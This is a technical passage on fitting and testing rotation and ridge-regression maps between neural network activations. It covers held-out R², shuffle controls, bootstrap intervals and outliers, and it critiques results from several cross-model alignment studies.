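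A learning curve shows whether there are enough pairs. We fit each map on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training documents, and score every fit on the same validation pairs. Once the number of pairs, n, far exceeds the number of dimensions, an unpenalised affine map scores below its ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n, so the gain from the last doubling is about as large as the gain still to come. For example, with a ceiling of 0.8 and 2,048 source dimensions, going from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs raises the expected score from 0.777 to 0.789, which leaves 0.011 to gain. If the curve is still rising steeply at the end, the score mainly reflects a shortage of data.

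With very few pairs, ridge regression is limited in another way. *StateBridge* proves that its predictions for the fitted inputs are always weighted sums of the training targets, whatever the penalty. The same holds for a new centred input x, whose prediction is

x(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Everything before Y in the prediction formula is a list of n weights, one for each training target, so each prediction is a weighted sum of those targets. Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps as large as 2,048 × 2,048 on 128 texts. After centring, 128 targets span at most 127 dimensions, so the predictions cannot vary outside those dimensions.

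### When to reduce the dimension first

Keeping only the leading principal components is useful when pairs are scarce, when a rotation has to connect models of different widths, or before whitening. With 50 components, a rotation has 1,225 free parameters and the affine map's matrix has 2,500. The number of components should stay well below the number of training pairs. When Gabriel and colleagues increased it, accuracy levelled off at 200 components. They later realised that 128 training texts can supply at most 127 informative components, having first taken the plateau as a property of the models.

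To fit a rotation, we have to reduce both models' activations to the same number of components, but for an affine map we need to reduce only the source. Least squares fits each target dimension separately, so reducing the target discards variance without making the remaining dimensions easier to predict. The main risk in reducing the source is losing a direction that has little variance but predicts the target well.

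If we reduce the target's dimensionality, we should still score the prediction on the full target space. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) converts the predicted components back to full activations before computing R², so the discarded variance counts as error.

### Choosing the ridge penalty

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the data, because ridge multiplies the weights along each source direction by s²/(s² + λ). If the activations are ten times larger, s² is a hundred times larger and the same λ has far less effect. Adding pairs also increases s². A fixed penalty such as the 10⁻⁴ that Gorbett and Jana use may therefore do little more than keep the equations solvable.

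λ is better expressed as a multiple of the average s² over all source directions. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* fixes the multiple at 0.01. A direction with average variance then keeps 99% of its weight, and one with a hundredth of the average keeps half. A fixed multiple avoids a search, but the right amount of shrinkage also depends on how well the source predicts the target. Trying multiples from 10⁻⁶ to 10 and keeping the one with the best validation score accounts for this. If the best multiple is at either end, the range is too narrow.

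Armstrong and colleagues choose the penalty by leave-one-out error, the error on each pair when the map is fitted on all the others. This doesn't require n separate fits. If eᵢ is the ordinary error on pair i and hᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, the leave-one-out error is

eᵢ / (1 − 1/n − hᵢ)

The method suits their data because they have one pair per prompt. With many tokens per document, the neighbours of the omitted token would stay in the fit, causing the same leak as splitting by token. The chosen penalty would then tend to be too small.

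When the penalty λ is very large, the ridge map is close to XᵀY/λ = UΣVᵀ/λ. This matrix connects the same pairs of directions as the rotation UVᵀ, but weights each pair by its covariance and shrinks them all. If validation selects a very large λ, the two maps may perform alike because there are too few activation pairs to fit a more detailed map.

### Outliers

Outliers in transformer activations are either unusually long vectors, often at the first token, or single directions with very large variance. Jiralerspong and Bricken found vectors up to ten times the median length in a Qwen model. Suppose every passage has 128 tokens, and the first token's vector is always the same and ten times as long as a typical vector elsewhere. A map that only distinguishes the first position from the rest would then have an R² of 0.44.

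Directions with very large variance affect the two maps differently. Suppose two models correspond exactly, but one direction has a standard deviation of 1 in the source and 10 in the target, while all the others together have variance 1 in both. The best scale factor for a rotation is then 5.5, which gives a pooled R² of 0.60. Predictions for the other directions are 5.5 times the correct size, so the R² for those directions alone is about −19. An unpenalised affine map can scale each direction separately, so it achieves an R² of 1.

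Ridge regression has a different weakness, since a penalty that looks mild can heavily shrink the weights on low-variance directions. Gabriel and colleagues found that two directions held 98–99.8% of the variance in the middle layers of their transformers. If two of 2,048 directions hold 99% of the variance, the others average about a hundredth of the mean variance per direction. A penalty of 0.01 times the average s² then halves the weights on a direction with that little variance.

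A simple precaution is to leave out the first token and any special tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken also exclude vectors more than twice the median length from each training step. When fitting a map, a pair has to be removed if either of its vectors is an outlier, and the same rule should apply to training and test pairs. The resulting score doesn't measure the fit at the excluded positions, which matters if the target model needs them to process the rest of the text. Ognev and colleagues first checked for outliers, and found no position in their chosen layers with activations more than eight times the median size. But typical activation lengths differed between their models by three orders of magnitude. A rotation without a scale factor, from the model with the longest activations to the one with the shortest, could therefore have an R² of around minus one million.

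### Fitting both maps on one split

The following pseudocode fits both a rotation with one scale factor and a ridge-penalised affine map to the same pairs. M is the matrix called Wᵀ in earlier sections.

```
input: X (n × p), Y (n × q), document label of each row

train, val, test = split documents 70 / 15 / 15
mx, my = column means of X[train], Y[train]
A, B   = X[train] - mx, Y[train] - my

R2(P, rows) = 1 - sum((Y[rows] - P)^2)
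                / sum((Y[rows] - column means of Y[rows])^2)

# rotation with one scale factor
U, S, Vt = thin_svd(A' B)            # A' is A transposed
Q = U Vt
c = sum(S) / sum((A Q)^2)

# affine map, penalty chosen on validation pairs
for a in 1e-6, 1e-5, ..., 10:
    lam   = a * sum(A^2) / p         # a times the average s^2
    M[a]  = solve(A'A + lam I, A'B)
    v[a]  = R2(my + (X[val] - mx) M[a], val)
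best = the a with the highest v[a]

# final scores
rotation = R2(my + c (X[test] - mx) Q,     test)
affine   = R2(my +   (X[test] - mx) M[best], test)
```

The two scores are comparable because they use the same training pairs, means, test pairs and denominator. Setting c to 1 gives the plain rotation. The code also runs when the widths differ, but if the source is wider than the target, Q maximises covariance and may not minimise the error. For a layer sweep, we would compute validation scores for every layer pair and run the last two lines only for the chosen pair. To predict the source from the target, we would run everything again with X and Y swapped.

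The number to report is the prediction error on test pairs, which is easy to confuse with the numerical error in solving for the map's weights. Gorbett and Jana fit ridge maps between two language models on about 1.55 million token pairs. They report a residual of about 10⁻¹² and describe even the middle layers as fitting to machine precision. A map with about 4,000 weights per target dimension could match about 1.55 million values exactly only if the two models were related by an exact affine map, so the residual is probably the numerical error rather than the prediction error.

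## Testing a fitted map on held-out pairs

A held-out R² is hard to judge until we know which target directions contribute to it and what R² the same procedure would give for two unrelated models.

### What to report alongside pooled R²

Pooled R² can hide large differences between target directions. To measure them, we find the target's principal directions on the training pairs, project the test targets and their predictions onto those directions, and compute R² for each direction or group of directions.

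| Principal directions of the target | Share of variance | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.95 |
| 2 to 10 | 25% | 0.60 |
| 11 to 100 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 101 to 2,048 | 5% | −0.20 |

Weighting each R² by its share of the variance gives the pooled score, 0.57 + 0.15 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.72. A map with an R² of 0.72 in every direction would have the same pooled score but preserve far more of the target. When Cloos and colleagues lowered the variance of a reference dataset's second direction, their synthetic data reached a higher regression score before reproducing that direction.

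We should subtract the target's training mean from both the prediction and the target before computing their cosine similarity. If the mean has length 3 and activations deviate from it by a length of about 1, two unrelated activations have a cosine of about 0.9. After centring, it is about 0. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* chose ridge penalties by held-out cosine, and the selected penalties were large, which shrinks every prediction. Since cosine ignores length, such a map can have a good cosine and an R² near 0. The shrinkage is harmless for a steering vector, whose length a researcher can set separately, but it matters if the prediction has to replace an activation.

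Retrieval accuracy should be compared with chance, which is 1/m when each mapped vector has one true partner among m candidates. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* uses about 1,000 test sentences, so chance is 0.1%. Accuracy was 0.2% without a map and 88.7% with the rotation, so almost none of the rotation's accuracy comes from the models' original coordinates already being aligned. For token-level pairs, we can restrict the candidates to occurrences of the same token, so that a map that carries only token identity scores at chance.

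We should also fit and score a separate map from target to source. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) does this with recorded neurons and a network's units. It combines the forward score F and the reverse score R into 2FR/(F + R), which is low when either score is low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.5. The paper avoids negative scores, for which the formula makes no sense, by using squared correlations instead of R². But a squared correlation is just as high when the predictions have the wrong scale, offset or even sign.

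A difference between the two scores may reflect the choice of layers. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) found that late layers of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b predict early layers of the same model much better than early layers predict late ones. The paper used a measure based on which inputs are close to each other, so its result does not show whether linear maps have the same asymmetry.

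### Uncertainty

The number of test tokens overstates the evidence behind a score, because the map's errors on tokens from one document tend to be similar. Suppose 200 test documents have 500 tokens each, and the errors on two tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.05. The 100,000 tokens are then worth only

100,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05) ≈ 3,850

independent ones, and an interval based on the token count would be about five times too narrow.

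Resampling whole documents avoids this. We draw 200 documents from the test set with replacement, keep all their tokens, recompute the score, and repeat this a thousand times. We take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. To compare two maps, we score both on each resample and use the interval for the difference between their scores. This procedure keeps the fitted maps fixed, so we also need to refit on several splits to see how much the choice of training documents matters.

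The unit to resample depends on the claim. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* resampled its 36 language pairs and obtained an interval of about two percentage points either side of 88.7%. But the 36 pairs come from only nine models, so one unusual model would affect eight pairs, and the interval is probably too narrow for conclusions about other languages.

### Shuffled pairs

For the shuffled-pair control, we permute the target rows of the training set, repeat the whole fit, including the choice of penalty, and score the new map on the correctly paired test data. Shuffling leaves each model's activations unchanged and removes only the correspondence between them. If the map fitted on true pairs scores clearly higher, the two models' activations correspond, but the control doesn't show how, because shuffling removes the correspondence in token identity along with any correspondence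 in meaning.

One permutation is not enough for a statistical test. If k out of K permutations score at least as high as the true pairing, the p-value is

(k + 1) / (K + 1)

*Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tests which categories of word a classifier can read from a language model's weights, uses 20 permutations. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, and a result has to beat all 20 permutations to reach it. With a single permutation, the p-value can't be lower than 1/2.

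If we report the best score from many layer pairs, the control has to select the best pair in the same way. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applies each permutation to all layers at once, takes the best score over all layer pairs, and compares the best unpermuted score with these permuted best scores. In its simulations with unrelated layers, correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the best one still gave scores that rose with the number of layers.

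Permuting individual rows can also make the baseline too low, because it destroys the order within each document or recording. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared models of EEG recordings made while people watched a television series. Because neighbouring moments of a recording resemble each other, the researchers shifted one sequence in time relative to the other instead of permuting its rows. For one family of EEG models, the share of nearest neighbours that matched those of the vision model DINOv2 rose with model size, but the time-shifted baseline rose about as fast.

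For text, the equivalent is to swap whole documents of equal length. This keeps positions aligned, so the baseline includes whatever position alone can predict.

Shuffling can miss a leak between training and test data if the leak depends on the order of the samples. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) re-examined studies that predict brain recordings from GPT2-XL. Early and late layers predicted best when neighbouring moments of a text could fall on both sides of the split, but middle layers predicted best when unbroken stretches of text were held out. The layers' scores under the two splits correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in another. Features with no linguistic content also scored very highly under the leaky split. We can run a similar check by replacing the source activations with random vectors that change slowly within each document and are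 generated separately for each one. Any clearly positive held-out R² then means there is a leak.

### The two floors

What a shuffled map should score depends on the type of map. Suppose source and target are unrelated, and each has been centred and whitened in d dimensions. For a new pair of row vectors x and y and any rotation Q fitted on other data, the expected squared error is

E‖xQ − y‖² = E‖x‖² + E‖y‖² − 2E[xQ · y] = d + d − 0 = 2d

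The target's variance is d, so R² = 1 − 2d/d = −1.

Without whitening, the floor is minus the source's total variance divided by the target's, so a floor of −0.25 in one direction becomes −4 when source and target are swapped. If the map whitens the source, rotates it and gives the result the target's covariance, its output has the target's variance and the floor is −1 again.

When the source and target are unrelated, the best ridge regression weights are zero. A well-chosen penalty shrinks the weights toward zero and gives an R² of about 0, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* found after shuffling. A weak penalty allows overfitting, which can push the score well below 0. No penalty can raise the average score above 0, because nothing computed from an unrelated source predicts the target better than its mean does.

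A score of −1 for a rotation and 0 for ridge therefore both mean there is no correspondence. The scales also differ above these values. The table shows the scores for whitened data when all canonical correlations are equal.

| Canonical correlation | Rotation | Affine map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding one scale factor to the rotation makes the scores easier to compare, because the rotation can then shrink its predictions too. The scaled rotation's floor is slightly below 0, because chance correlations in the training pairs keep the fitted factor above 0. With 50,000 pairs and 2,048 whitened dimensions, the floor is about −0.03.

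*Thinking in Different Spaces* mapped activations between 20 pairs of language models using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On held-out questions, ridge regression had an average R² of 0.343 when fitted on true activation pairs and −0.274 when fitted on shuffled ones, while a rotation fitted on true pairs had −0.557. The paper concludes that the spaces are not compatible up to rotation because the rotation scored below the shuffled ridge map. But if the source and target have equal variance, a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs would score about −1, so −0.557 may be well above the rotation's own baseline.

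On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the plain rotation scored −1.290, which means it predicted the activations worse than their mean does. Unequal variances or the lack of a constant shift could explain a score below −1. Testing whether the rotation captures any correspondence would require shuffling the pairs and refitting it.

### The protein-folding shuffle test

The same problem affects a comparison of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 in *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026). These models predict a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. The activations are the vectors each model keeps for every pair of amino acids in the chain. The map whitens the source, rotates it and gives it the target's covariance. In the later layers, its test R² is about 0.9 for ESMFold and OpenFold, and 0.7 to 0.8 for ESMFold and Boltz-1.

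Lu and colleagues then shuffled the correspondence, refitted several kinds of map and scored them on test data.

| Map | Test R² after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression and canonical correlation analysis | 0.1 to 0.25 |
| Rotation without whitening | Between the other scores |
| Rotation with whitening | About −1 |
| Random rotation | About −1 |

They conclude that ridge partly fits marginal statistics, meaning properties of each model's activations on their own. They interpret the whitened rotation's low score as a sign that it captures only genuine correspondence, and give this as a reason to use it.

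This doesn't follow, because any rotation between unrelated whitened spaces scores −1 by arithmetic, including the random rotation, which captures nothing. Lu and colleagues attribute the negative scores to the rotation being unable to recover the target's mean. But the mean is easy to add back after centring, and the score is still −1 because the predictions vary as much as the target. The paper's main text describes the shuffled scores of the whitened rotation as near zero, which contradicts both the appendix and the derivation above.

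The positive ridge scores are puzzling. A complete shuffle should give an average held-out R² of at most 0, and scores of 0.1 to 0.25 across layers are too consistent to be chance. The vectors may have been shuffled only within each protein, which would keep differences between proteins aligned. If those differences make up 20% of the target's variance and the source encodes them in separate directions, ridge could still score about 0.2 on new proteins. But the whitened rotation would also benefit and score about −0.6, and Lu and colleagues found it close to a random rotation, so this explanation is less likely.

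Another possible cause is an uncentred R², which gives credit for predicting the target's mean. If the mean accounts for 20% of the target's raw squared length, a map that outputs only the mean scores 0.2. Subtracting one overall average from all dimensions, instead of each dimension's own mean, has a similar effect. This would fit the remark about the target's mean, particularly if the ridge map had a constant shift and the rotation did not. Ridge would then be fitting a marginal statistic, but the problem would be in how R² was computed. The published figures don't show whether this happened. Scoring the training mean as a constant prediction would check for it, since a correctly centred R² should never give that prediction more than 0.

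The main finding probably holds either way. Even if the mean accounted for a quarter of the raw squared length and the map recovered it, a reported R² of 0.9 would correspond to a centred score of 0.87, and a reported 0.75 to 0.67. The shuffling test is much less useful for choosing between ridge and a rotation. It also can't show how much of the agreement comes from simple facts, such as how far apart two amino acids are in the chain, because shuffling removes that agreement too.

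### A test with 50 pairs

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Dead Weights, Live Signals*, ran a shuffle test before connecting several language models into one system. They gave 50 simple factual questions to Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and recorded each model's activation at the last token, three quarters of the way through its layers. A ridge map from Llama to Qwen with a penalty of 1 had an R² of 0.299. When they permuted the Qwen activations and refitted the map, R² was −0.243. They take the negative score to confirm that the original map captures shared meaning.

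We would expect an overfitted map to get a negative score on unrelated data, so the evidence is the gap of 0.54 between the two scores. But the test used only one permutation, which can't give a p-value below ½.

They also don't say how they split the questions into training and test sets. Ridge regression with a constant shift can't score below 0 on its own training pairs, because setting every weight to zero would score 0 with no penalty. The −0.243 must therefore come from held-out questions or from applying the shuffled map to the true pairs. A 70/30 split, as in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, would leave only 15 test questions. If there was no split, 0.299 is a training score and may be mostly overfitting.

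Even with a proper split, matched pairs could beat shuffled ones because of a coarse feature, such as whether the answer is a person, a place or a number. The test suggests that the two models group these questions in related ways, but it can't estimate the linear ceiling. Armstrong and colleagues give the small number of questions as one reason their score is lower than in earlier work. With so few pairs, repeating the test with a thousand permutations and many random splits would take little time and show whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

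### Controls that keep the true pairing

To measure how much of the score depends on the source's training, we replace the source with a randomly initialised copy, fit a new map from it to the trained target, and repeat this for several initialisations. If the untrained source scores nearly as well as the trained one, the input and the architecture explain most of the result. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) used this comparison to predict brain activity from language models. Training improved the predictions for all three architectures tested, but more for GPT-2 than for the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time.

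A higher score from the trained source may still reflect only token identity, so we also need a baseline that uses only token and position. The simplest version predicts each token's average target activation in the training documents and uses the overall mean for tokens that don't appear there. For position, we can use the features from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which are u, u², u³, log(1 + n) and u log(1 + n), where u runs from 0 at the start of a transcript to 1 at the end and n is the number of tokens. A larger version adds who is speaking and the position within each segment of the conversation.

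We then add the baseline's predictions to the source as extra columns and refit the affine map. Suppose the baseline scores 0.45, the source alone 0.60, and the two together 0.65. The source adds 0.20, which is 36% of the variance that token and position leave unexplained. For the training rows, each token's average should leave out the document being predicted, because a rare token's average would otherwise reveal the activation we are trying to predict.

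A second training run of the target model, started from different random weights, gives a realistic standard for good agreement. If the second run predicts the target with an R² of 0.70, a different model that scores 0.65 does nearly as well as a retrained copy. In McCann's test of rotations between nine runs of Pythia-70m, the autoencoder's reconstruction scores were between 0.85 and 0.99, lowest at the input to the first layer. In a much smaller two-layer transformer that McCann also tested, the gap from the autoencoder's own score was at most 0.025. A second run's score is not a strict upper limit, because a larger source model may contain more of the target's information than a second run does.

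Finally, testing the map on data from another distribution shows whether it depends on the kind of text used to fit it. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, maps fitted on 200 TruthfulQA questions had an average R² of −3.83 on GSM8K problems, and maps fitted on GSM8K averaged −1.73 on TruthfulQA. The paper concludes that the two kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces. But if the new source activations varied only in directions that the map ignores, the map would predict a constant. Its R² would be 0 if that constant equaled the new target mean, and below 0 only to the extent that the two differed.

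Much of the error could therefore come from a wrong average prediction. If the target's variance is 1 and the squared distance between the average prediction and the new target mean is 3, R² is −2 even when the map predicts every deviation from the mean perfectly. To separate the two kinds of error, we can compute R² again after centring the new predictions and the new targets on their own means. The map needs only a new constant shift if this score is good. A poor score means that the linear relation itself has changed or that the original fit was too weak to generalize.

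### Reading the scores together

| Pattern | Likely reading | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Training R² is high and held-out R² is low | The map has overfitted, or the test texts differ from the training texts. | Try more documents and a stronger penalty, then recentre the test predictions and targets. |
| Held-out affine R² is high and rotation R² is low | The target is linearly predictable, but scales or angles differ, or only some directions correspond. | Add a scale factor to the rotation, then whiten both spaces. |
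| Both are high on held-out pairs | Distances and angles largely match in the target's high-variance directions. The models may still use different features. | Compute R² per principal direction and compare with token identity and position. |
| The source predicts the target, but not the reverse | The source may contain the target's information and more, or the two models may have most of their variance in different directions. | Compute R² per principal direction both ways, along with the canonical correlations. |
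| R² is high and retrieval is poor | The map predicts a few large directions but misses the smaller differences that tell inputs apart. | Compute R² for the smaller directions and look at which inputs the map confuses. |
| R² is high after shuffling | The score is uncentred or comes from training pairs, or the shuffle left groups or positions aligned. | Score a constant prediction, then shuffle across all groups and positions. |

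## What has been measured between trained models

Few comparisons of trained models report a held-out R² for both a rotation and an affine map. Most report retrieval accuracy, cosine similarity or a classifier's accuracy, so their scores are not on the same scale. The results below are ordered by how much the two models have in common, starting with two versions of one network.

### Two versions of one model

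Shang and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for ten epochs. After each epoch, they whitened the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, fitted a rotation between them, and compared the displacements between inputs' activations in the two models. In the deep layers, the cosine between corresponding displacements fell from 1.0 to 0.72. They found an average of 0.73 for pairs of separately trained language models, so fine-tuning can change a network's deep layers a good deal.

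Checkpoints from a single training run can also differ by more than a rotation. *Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), a blog post about the Pythia-70m experiment, compares layer 3 at step 3,000 of one run with the same layer at the final step, 143,000. A sparse autoencoder scored 0.907 on its own checkpoint's activations, −0.86 on the other checkpoint's, and 0.73 on the other's after a rotation. Between finished runs, a rotation brought the score to at least 0.85. An early checkpoint may therefore differ more from the finished model than another finished model does, but this result comes from one layer of one run, and McCann calls it the most doubtful part of the experiment.

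### Different random seeds

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared dozens of vision networks, including copies of the same architecture trained from different random seeds. For each pair of layers, they fitted a reordering of the units, a Procrustes rotation and a linear regression, and scored each map by the correlation between mapped and target activations. The rotation scored nearly as high as the regression. Reordering scored lower but clearly above chance, so individual units partly correspond, as one would expect when a nonlinear function is applied to each unit separately.

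The two maps look closer by correlation than by R², because correlation doesn't penalise predictions that are too large. In the earlier example with canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, the affine map scores 0.67 and the rotation 0.60 by correlation, but they score 0.45 and 0.20 by R².

Most of the alignment appeared within the first epoch of training, well before the networks classified images accurately. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input statistics and architecture cause much of it, rather than convergence on the same final solution. A good rotation between seeds is therefore weaker evidence of what the networks learned about the task. Alignment was highest in early layers and fell with depth. On 17 altered versions of the ImageNet images, early layers stayed as well aligned as on ordinary images, while later layers became less aligned.

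The main score in the Pythia-70m experiment does not measure prediction directly. Without a rotation, the autoencoder's average score on sibling runs ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the site, and was negative from the second block onward. After a rotation, the range was 0.85 to 0.99. McCann's post describes no separate batch of activations for testing the rotation.

A calibration test in *Features of SAEs are universal* makes these scores less informative. Random Gaussian vectors with the right mean and covariance scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so the autoencoder can evidently reconstruct almost anything with the right covariance. A rotation that aligned only the two models' high-variance directions could therefore restore much of the score without matching activations on individual inputs. The R² of the rotated activations against the target model's, measured on new text, would test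 whether they match input by input.

McCann also reports that the autoencoders' decoder columns matched closely across runs before any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. If a random rotation separates the two models, their feature directions should be almost perpendicular, and even the best match among 16,384 random columns in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. The autoencoders may have started from the same random decoder, with many columns barely moving during training, in which case the high cosines would be weak evidence that the models' features match.

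The fitted rotations look random. Their average distance from the identity matrix is 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. A test comparing their eigenvalues with those of random rotations gives a p-value of about 1.000. The test assumes independent draws, but the eigenvalues of a large random rotation are spread more evenly than that, which makes the high p-value less striking. The randomness shows only that the two coordinate systems are unrelated, since a rotation fitted between two unrelated models would probably look random too.

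### The same family and different families

An informal study posted online in 2026, by someone who had worked in interpretability for about four weeks, compared six models of one to three billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. It used 10,000 texts, nine depths per model, and a version of CKA that corrects for upward bias in finite samples. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an average CKA of 0.61 over all pairs of layers. The averages for the four pairs of models from different families were between 0.05 and 0.11. None of 500 permutations scored as high as the true pairing.

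The author then tested whether classifiers would still work on mapped activations, using a rotation for the one pair of equal width and ridge and low-rank maps for the others. A classifier that predicted the next token from the larger Llama's last layer was right 63.4% of the time on that model's own activations and 58.9% of the time on activations mapped from the smaller Llama by ridge regression. Limiting the map to rank 256 lowered accuracy to 51.2%, and rank 4 lowered it to 19.1%, so the relation between the two models uses many dimensions. Accuracy was only 4.9% with the ridge map from Gemma to Qwen, although classifiers on the two models' own activations reached 66.8% and 75.3%.

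Both results probably exaggerate the contrast between families. Meta made the two Llama models by pruning the same larger model, and they share a tokenizer, so they are not independent. The Gemma–Qwen result may suffer from mismatched positions. The paper reports the agreement between the two models as a ceiling of 10.3%. But if two classifiers are right 66.8% and 75.3% of the time on the same tokens, both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 42% of them (66.8 + 75.3 − 100). The much lower reported figure suggests that the paired activations often came from different places in the text.

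Studies that match the inputs more carefully find much closer relations across families. Ognev and colleagues found an average affine R² of 0.61 after aligning token positions. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compared sentence averages instead of tokens, using five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, each trained on a different language. Their average CKA at the last layer was 0.71 for translated sentences and 0.18 after shuffling. The shuffled score is close to the informal study's highest cross-family values, which used bias-corrected CKA, so raw CKA scores from the two studies are not comparable.

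### Different architectures

Gabriel and colleagues compared four transformers (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B) with Mamba-1.4B, which has no attention. They wrote two sets of 200 short texts and used 160 from each for the main tests, excluding code and non-English texts. They averaged activations over each text's tokens, fitted maps on 128 texts and tested retrieval among the remaining 32, so chance was 3%.

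They tried two kinds of map: a separate least-squares map for each ordered pair of models, and a common space for all five. To build the common space, they reduced each model's activations to 100 principal components, rotated all five sets towards their average, and recomputed the average, repeating the rotation and averaging until the average stopped changing. To translate between two models, they rotated both into this space.

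| Depth | Pairwise linear maps | Common rotated space |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer, first set of texts | 82% | 91% |
| Final layer, second set of texts | 85% | 93% |
| 25% to 75% depth, first set of texts | 56–67% | 26–40% |

The linear maps must have overfitted badly, because they were fitted with no penalty on so few texts. The common space had far fewer parameters and drew on five models at once. The rotation's lead at the final layer is therefore not evidence that the models differ only by a rotation. A ridge map fitted on the same 100 components would be a fairer comparison.

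Mamba matched other models well under linear maps despite its state-space design. Before any map was fitted, pairs that included Mamba had the least overlap in which texts were nearest neighbours. With pairwise linear maps, however, the best of the 20 results, 97%, was between Mamba and SmolLM2. Results depended more on the kind of text than on this difference in design. In separate tests with ten candidates, matching in the common space was correct for 90% of commands and lists but only 30% of mathematical expressions, against a chance level of 10%. Adding code and other languages to the fit raised retrieval on new texts of those kinds from 45% to 84% and lowered it by two percentage points on ordinary English.

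### Vision and language

Shang and colleagues report the broadest set of rotation scores, comparing 25 vision transformers and 19 language models. They gave photographs to the vision models and the matching captions to the language models. They kept 500 principal components of each model's activations, whitened them, fitted one rotation per pair of models on 10,000 items, and scored it on another 10,000.

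| Pair | Displacement cosine | Approximate R² of the rotation | Approximate R² with a scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Two vision models | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| One of each | 0.31 | −0.38 | 0.10 |

The R² columns are converted from the cosines rather than taken from published figures. The conversion treats the cosine as the mean canonical correlation, which is a good approximation in 500 whitened dimensions. By this estimate, a rotation recovers about half of the whitened variance between two language models but only a tenth between a vision model and a language model. The cross-modal relation is still real, since untrained networks score close to zero. It also doesn't depend on CLIP's training with captions, since DINO-Large, which learned from images alone, scored 0.306 with Llama3-8B, compared with 0.311 for CLIP-Large.

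Agreement was stronger in the leading components. With 20 components instead of 500, the cosine rose to 0.84 between language models, 0.69 between vision models and 0.43 between language and vision models. Averaging also raised agreement. When each item was the average activation for a concept such as "dog", the 500-component scores were 0.91, 0.73 and 0.49. Averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one photograph or word. Closely related concepts could also be split between the fitting and test sets, which may have made the test easier.

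Shang and colleagues emphasise that models agree more on displacements than on the positions of single inputs, for which the cosine between two language models is only 0.36. Most of this difference probably arises because they add each model's own mean back to its activations after fitting the rotation. Without this step, the cosine for single inputs would be about the same as for displacements. If the two means are perpendicular and each is as long as a typical centred activation, adding them halves the cosine from 0.73 to about 0.36. The difference is therefore weak evidence that displacements are a special kind of shared structure.

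### Does the relation improve with model size?

Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, tested whether model size affects the match before and after ridge regression. They used 16 image encoders from five families, with 15 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Their main test compares each encoder with itself. The encoder processed images of the same astronomical objects from two telescope surveys, and ridge regression predicted its vectors for one survey from its vectors for the other.

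The score is the share of an object's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both spaces, with neighbours ranked by cosine among 3,277 held-out objects. A rotation, even with a scale factor, preserves all cosines, so it cannot change the score. An affine map can change it, and one fitted by ridge regression on 13,107 objects raised the average overlap from 0.022 to 0.042 (about 0.2 to 0.4 shared neighbours per object), where chance is 0.003.

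The improvement from ridge regression grew with model size in all five families. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the neighbour overlap after ridge regression rose by 0.0072 more than the overlap before it (95% interval 0.0034 to 0.0111). Larger encoders often have wider vectors, which give the map more weights to fit. Hoy and colleagues therefore repeated the test with every encoder reduced to 256 principal components. The difference in trend was 0.0086, so extra width does not explain it. The extra width may have hidden part of the effect, since wide vectors also make overfitting worse. The effect is tiny, at less than a tenth of one neighbour per tenfold increase in parameters.

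Their comparison of different encoders on the same survey is more relevant to trained models in general. Across 101 pairs from different families, ridge regression raised the average overlap from 0.05 to 0.11, with improvements in both directions for every pair. The gain tended to increase with the size of the smaller model in the pair, but the pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 16 encoders. Mapping from a larger model to a smaller one worked about as well as the reverse.

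The fitted maps in the main test were far from rotations. Their distance from the nearest scaled rotation was about 0.9 times their norm, and in the median map, 5% of the directions supplied 90% of the gain. The underlying relation may be less uneven than this, because least squares shrinks every direction it cannot predict. A weak relation therefore produces a map that looks unlike a rotation even if the predictable part is one.

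Other studies find that alignment measured without a flexible map also improves with scale. Shang and colleagues found higher displacement cosines for larger models. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, average CKA rose with each increase in training text from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, although the models trained on the two largest amounts also had three times as many parameters.

### Why the studies disagree about depth

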